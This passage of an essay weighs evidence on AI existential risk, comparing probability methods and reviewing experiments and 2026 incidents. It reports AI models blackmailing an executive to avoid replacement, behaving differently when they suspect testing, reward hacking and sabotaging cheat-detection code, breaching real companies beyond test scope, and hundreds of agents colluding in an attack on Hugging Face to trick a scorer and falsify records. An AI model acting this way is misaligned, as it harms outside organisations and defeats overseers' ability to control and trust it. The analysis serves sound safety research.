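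They say the challenges to each story are structurally independent of those to the others. But in the published version of the paper they also admit that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap to some extent, because an AI system in conflict with humanity would be harder to control. The method allows for this only if forecasters estimate conditional probabilities. If the moderate optimist realises that, once alignment has failed, oversight has an 80 percent chance of failing instead of 50, the chance of destruction rises from 6.25 to 10 percent.

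The philosopher Leonard Dung replies in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that this method can set only an upper limit on the risk, because it may miss ways to survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might hold one another in check even if none of them shared human goals. A fifth story with a 30 percent chance would lower the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25 to about 4.4 percent. Adding up routes to destruction gives a lower limit, because it may miss some routes. Dung recommends using both methods to bound the true probability. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

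Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are happy to add the fifth story. They doubt they have missed much, and compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away. But people have often seen friends miss parties and have never seen humanity survive extremely powerful AI, so the comparison overstates how confident anyone can be that the list is complete.

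Dung's method is useful for finding mistakes, but agreement between the two estimates may mean very little. Cappelen and colleagues note that negating any premise of an earlier argument by Dung creates a survival story. For the alignment fan, the premises of the matching argument for destruction are that no technical barrier stops powerful AI (90 percent), nobody bans it (80 percent), alignment fails (50 percent) and oversight fails (60 percent). These probabilities multiply to 21.6 percent, the same figure as from the survival stories. The two methods agree because each number in one is 100 percent minus a number in the other, so if the forecaster has misjudged alignment, both answers are wrong by the same amount.

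The estimates also have to be about the same event. Dung's earlier argument was about humans losing power to AI, while Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of personal autonomy over a few thousand years, but not the loss of political control alone. A lower limit on the probability of the first event could be higher than an upper limit on the probability of the second even if both limits are correct.

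Agreement would be more impressive if the estimates used different inputs. One group might estimate the chance of particular disasters, such as an attack with an engineered virus, from what is known about laboratories and terrorism. This would give a lower limit on the total risk. Another group might get an upper limit by estimating the chance of survival from the history of bans on dangerous technology and the record of attempts to control AI systems. But limits as far apart as 1 percent and 48 percent will hardly ever conflict, so their agreement would be little reason to trust either.

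### The sceptics' case and the reply to it

A sceptic can use the table of premises to argue that the best-known arguments depend on one weak idea, instrumental convergence. This is the claim that systems with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, grants that AI systems might seek power but denies that this gives them a reason to destroy humanity. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it does not follow that more power is always in his interest. Svarc thinks the argument needs a much stronger premise, namely that for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best option is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. He also points out that nation states have conflicting goals and long-term plans, and that nobody would infer from this alone that they will destroy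 humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they are similarly strong, but people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI system. They also say they meant to give reasons for lowering the probability that alignment will succeed, not to prove that it will fail. But they concede that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may not work if nothing is known about the AI's goals. One way to strengthen the case is to assume that people will treat AI systems badly, by constantly replacing them and frustrating their goals, but this adds a premise that could be false.

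The sceptic can add that the same people make several of the arguments. Eight of the ten arguments are listed with writers who had discussed them favourably, and the AI researchers Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo each appear under three. Someone whose picture of AI makes one argument convincing will probably find the others convincing too, so an error in that picture could affect several of them.

People have also selected the arguments for AI risk because of their conclusion, whereas a GCM can produce results its builders didn't expect. Suppose that clever people would certainly have found ten such arguments if the risk were serious, and would have had a 90 percent chance of finding them if it were negligible. The likelihood ratio for the existence of the list is then 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so the list is almost no evidence that the risk is serious. Koçak and colleagues found more than 30 mechanisms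 on each side of the debate, so counting them doesn't show which side is right.

This is a strong case against relying on the number of arguments, but a weaker one against the arguments themselves, since a lawyer who is paid to defend a client may still have good evidence. A premise can also appear in many arguments because it is well supported, as the physics of radiation appears in every GCM. The premise that AI will become more powerful has some support. Cappelen and colleagues cite scaling laws, which predict how much more accurate a language model will become with more computing power. Critics answer that greater accuracy will not give AI the ability to plan, but researchers can test whether it does.

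The premises about AI's goals and the failure of human defences are much less secure than the physics of carbon dioxide, even though experiments and incidents bear on both. People on the two sides mostly accept the same facts but disagree about what will follow from them. Koçak and colleagues found that claims about causes and forecasts accounted for about two-thirds of the basic disagreements on existential risk, while disputes about current facts accounted for 19 percent. The arguments for AI risk therefore share some of the most disputed premises, whereas hardly any climate scientist doubts the core that GCMs share.

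### Some serious risk, or a particular probability

Dethier's point about contrast classes applies here too. The claim "AI poses a serious risk" has one alternative, that it does not, so arguments that all conclude that AI is dangerous can in principle favour the claim over its alternative. The claim is also fairly easy to support, because one route to catastrophe is enough. To show that the risk is small, a critic who refutes the misalignment argument would also have to answer the arguments about misuse, competition and gradual decline.

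But we need to define "serious" as a probability before we can tell what the arguments support. Several arguments on the list give a reason for some risk without indicating how much. AI Impacts makes this objection to the argument that AI will help small groups carry out destructive projects, writing that it "poses an effect, but says nothing about its strength". Such an argument is as consistent with a risk of one in a million as with one in ten. If "serious" means at least 1 percent, the argument can't establish a serious risk without further support.

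Agreement provides even less support for a particular estimate of the risk. Four of the five forecasters in the table of survival stories put the risk above 5 percent, but their estimates range from 6.25 to 65.6 percent. Choosing among these estimates requires finding out how likely alignment, oversight and the two plateaus are, and a longer list of arguments would not help with that.

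## Experiments, incidents and forecasts as separate evidence on AI risk

Anyone estimating how likely alignment and oversight are to succeed can look at how AI systems behave. Researchers have proved theorems about ideal agents, trained systems that misbehave, and put the most capable models through staged tests. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real companies' computers during testing. These findings could work like a hierarchy of climate models, where each level checks something the simpler one left out, or they could be a few findings counted several times.

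### From theorems to staged tests

The simplest level is mathematical. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues considered agents that always choose the best action for their goal. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and reach any of three others. If the values of the four outcomes are random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does best to keep running in three cases out of four. With n outcomes open to a running agent, the share is n/(n + 1). The paper's theorem extends this reasoning to many environments, where the best policy for most goals keeps more options open.

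But developers do not choose goals at random, and a trained system may not act optimally. The theorem shows why a badly chosen goal could be dangerous, but not whether training produces such goals.

Some evidence on AI risk comes from experiments on trained models. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but showed the user requesting it for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not the cause. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect in much smaller models in *Model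 Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

These researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, whereas staged tests take models trained for ordinary use and give them tools and a longer task. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. Most models no longer tried blackmail when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's assigned goal.

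The models came from different companies, but one team wrote the scenario and left the models few other ways to protect their goals. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it concluded it was being tested.

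These studies are not much like a climate model hierarchy, in which models at every level calculate how much heat escapes to space. The theorem is about how many options an agent has, the training experiments are about bad habits that spread from one task to others, and the blackmail test is about a conflict between a model and its employer. Someone could accept any one of these findings and reject the other two.

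Research on cheating comes closest to linking the levels. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage research code meant to detect cheating 12 percent of the time. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The researchers changed one thing and observed the effect, as Held recommended for climate models. Their results also suggest looking in real incidents for wider misbehaviour by models that have learned to cheat.

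### Four developers and one testing firm

Between July and September 2026 the public learned that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These disclosures look like four replications. If they were independent and each doubled the odds that advanced models are dangerous, together they would multiply those odds by 16.

However, all four companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches were all part of one issue. The firm's test environment should have been cut off from the internet but was not.

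The fullest incident report is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model, Claude, had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company.

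Other developers describe the same coincidence. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), that one of its models attacked a real website because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Google's model guessed a password. Willison also quotes Meta's spokesperson, who likewise blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Some of these breaches may have come from the same exercise.

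The open network was therefore one fault rather than four. The models' reactions to it are more informative because the developers had trained the models separately, and the reactions differed. Opus 4.7, the oldest Anthropic model in the incidents, recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Google says its model stopped in all three of its cases.

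Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models also faced different targets and clues. These accounts come mostly from the companies that built the models, which have an interest in how the incidents look.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found similar behaviour in its own tests. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from both companies took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. CyberScoop describes one incident in which an OpenAI model used access credentials left behind by another agent. Irregular's mistake cannot explain these cases, but they involve two of the same developers and the same kind of test. The evidence therefore extends beyond one faulty network, but it covers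 much less than a survey of how AI behaves in ordinary use would.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in OpenAI's own tests in July 2026, when the company launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the incident took place during internal evaluations, though The Irish Times links it to Irregular.

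For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Two of them are from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 95 percent of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also read one another's messages. When one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. The 700 attackers therefore do not amount to 700 independent observations.

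Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the required way, and many agents had worked this out. They could already produce answers by other means, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them, although OpenAI was not using such a check.

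The investigators studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60 agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records.

The investigators got these figures by using copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the motives, and they did not have time to check the classifications closely. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators noted that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. An error in how GPT-5.6 Sol describes motives could affect all 100 classifications.

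### What the rival explanations predict

There are three main explanations for the 2026 incidents. The tests may have been badly set up, the models may have been pursuing a high score regardless of their instructions, or they may have had broader aims that nobody intended. The table shows what each explanation predicts and how well it fits.

| Explanation | Prediction | Breaches in Irregular's tests | Hugging Face attack |
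|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty test set-up | Models attack real systems by mistake and stop when they realise it | Fits most runs, but Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs | Impossible tasks contributed, but the agents knew that the attack was out of scope |
| Pursuit of a test score | Models break rules when it helps their score, and deceive mainly the scorer | Fits, since the models kept to the assigned task | Fits the main motive, but some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others |
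| Broader misaligned aims | Models misbehave when no score is at stake, and hide it from people | Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own | Agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but nobody tested them without a score |

A faulty set-up explains why Irregular's tests could reach real companies, but not why a model continued after recognising that a company was real. Anthropic replies that the model assumed the real company was part of the challenge, at least in two of the four runs, and describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. This explanation is plausible for those two runs, but it would be a weak defence of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. One of those agents reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

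The pursuit of a score explains the most about the agents' behavior, including their interest in the scorer and their attempts to falsify records of their own actions, which seemed aimed at the scorer rather than at people. But several agents risked failing in order to send useful information to other agents, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. They might have done this because OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate in some settings, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

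The evidence against broader aims is weaker. If someone starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to have broader aims or to be pursuing a score, and finding little reasoning about hiding from people is three times as likely when the system is pursuing a score, the probability of broader aims falls from 50 to 25 percent. But a system with broader aims might not write down its plans to hide them, and the software that searched the records could have missed some of this reasoning. If the finding is only 1.2 times as likely when the system is pursuing a score, the probability of broader aims falls to about 45 percent.

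The explanations also partly overlap. A system that disobeys its instructions and breaks into a company to improve its test score is already pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security, and traced the behaviour back to May. The experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues gives a further reason for concern, because learning to cheat led their model to misbehave more widely, though nobody has shown that this happened at OpenAI.

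Further tests could distinguish between the explanations. Developers could give the same model only solvable exercises, tell it exactly how the scorer works, or watch it do ordinary, unscored work. If the misbehaviour stopped in all three cases, that would be strong evidence against the model having broader aims. Investigators would also need to know what the training had rewarded. The Decoder describes METR's proposal to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, through investigations that could take weeks or months.

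Outside reviews do not always provide separate evidence either. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's own report. Reviewers who rely only on the report can find bad arguments in it, but they cannot discover incidents it left out.

### Four months, from one set of measurements

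Forecasts of how quickly AI will improve bear on the arguments' shared premise that AI will become much more powerful. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later.

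Three estimates that the horizon doubles about every four months all rely on METR's measurements, so their agreement shows that different people can fit similar curves to the same data. The UK AI Security Institute gives 4.2 months, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead gives 4 to 4.5, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four. The institute's figure uses the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time instead of half, but it comes from the same tasks.

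An error in that data would affect all of them. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Between the two Claude models, the horizon grew from 60 to 320 minutes, a factor of about 5.3. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. If the later value was 20 percent too high and should have been about 267 minutes, the horizon doubled only 2.2 times, or once every 4.2 months.

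The starting date matters even more. In METR's January figures, the doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about 196 days since 2019. A horizon of 16 hours would grow to a working month of 160 hours in about 13 months if it doubled every four months, and in about 23 months if it doubled every seven. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the newest models are beyond the range where the trend is well supported.

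Benchmark scores also provide evidence of faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). These scores combine many tests, so a flaw in METR's timed tasks would not necessarily affect them.

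But they are not fully separate from the forecasts either. METR relied on Anthropic's version of the index and on unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also produced the time horizons and supplied two of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. It may have done all this work well, but people who count its findings as agreement among several sources are often relying on one organisation.

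The assessment did provide a small test of an earlier prediction. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected AI research to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The estimate of 1.9 suggests that he was too cautious, though it measures the growth of one company's scores, which may not be exactly what he was predicting.

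### Panels that disagree

Larger groups of forecasters disagree widely about when AI will match human abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports a median date of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Both dates assume such AI arrives before 2100. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast in July 2026 was October 2032.

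The gap exists partly because the forecasts answer different questions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Metaculus uses a list of specific tests. Dates of 2032 for one and 2050 for the other could both be right. The experts and superforecasters, who answered the same question, nearly agree, but they read many of the same reports and could share a mistaken picture of how AI develops.

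In a tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. A single event with a probability of 8.6 percent is not shocking, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks.

The same groups disagreed widely about the danger from AI. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. They had spent months discussing the question and were rewarded for persuading one another, but their estimates changed little. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5 percent for extinction or a similarly severe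 loss of human control. That question covered more outcomes and did not set a 2100 deadline, so the higher figure does not replicate either estimate.

Short-term predictions have not settled the dispute. The institute later scored the tournament's forecasts for the period up to 2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have proved little about extinction, since someone can predict next year's test scores well and still misjudge whether people will keep control of powerful machines.

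### What climate science has that this evidence lacks

Climate scientists can use laboratory measurements to calculate the heating from added carbon dioxide, but AI researchers have no equivalent calculation. The theorem about power-seeking doesn't predict how often a trained system will seek power, and nobody can calculate from a model's training data how often it will break its instructions. Researchers can measure such rates in a staged test, but changing the scenario may change the measured rate severalfold, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

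The record of incidents is also short and patchy. Thermometer records go back to the nineteenth century, while most serious AI incidents happened within a few months of 2026. Outsiders learn mainly about cases that a developer reports or a journalist discovers. Google decided that its breaches did not require public disclosure, and confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal found out. More recorded incidents in 2027 could mean worse behaviour, more agents in use, or better reporting.

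Climate scientists have also compared 17 old projections of global temperature with what happened. AI forecasters have begun to do the same for models' test scores, but there is no comparable record of predictions and outcomes for AI catastrophes. The nearest substitute would be predictions of lesser events, such as how often a new model will take unauthorized actions in a given kind of work. Developers could publish these predictions before each release and let others score their accuracy.

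People who favour acting now reply that they do not need any of this to justify precautions. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and a precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.2 percent, so the median expert and the median superforecaster should both support it. If it costs 10 units, the threshold is 2 percent, and only the median expert should support it. The dispute about probabilities therefore matters mainly for expensive precautions.

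Some precautions would also help whether the incidents came from faulty tests, the pursuit of scores or broader misaligned aims. These include checking that a test network is closed, watching the agents while they run, and removing impossible tasks. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Waiting for a longer record before acting could be harmful if the next incident does more damage.

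The reply is weaker as an argument for stopping development altogether. A long pause would delay whatever benefits AI can bring, and whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how likely catastrophe is and whether other developers would stop too. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the attack, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a collective slowdown. A company can justify a short pause to repair its tests without knowing whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.4 or 5 percent, but a government considering a ban lasting decades would need a much better estimate.
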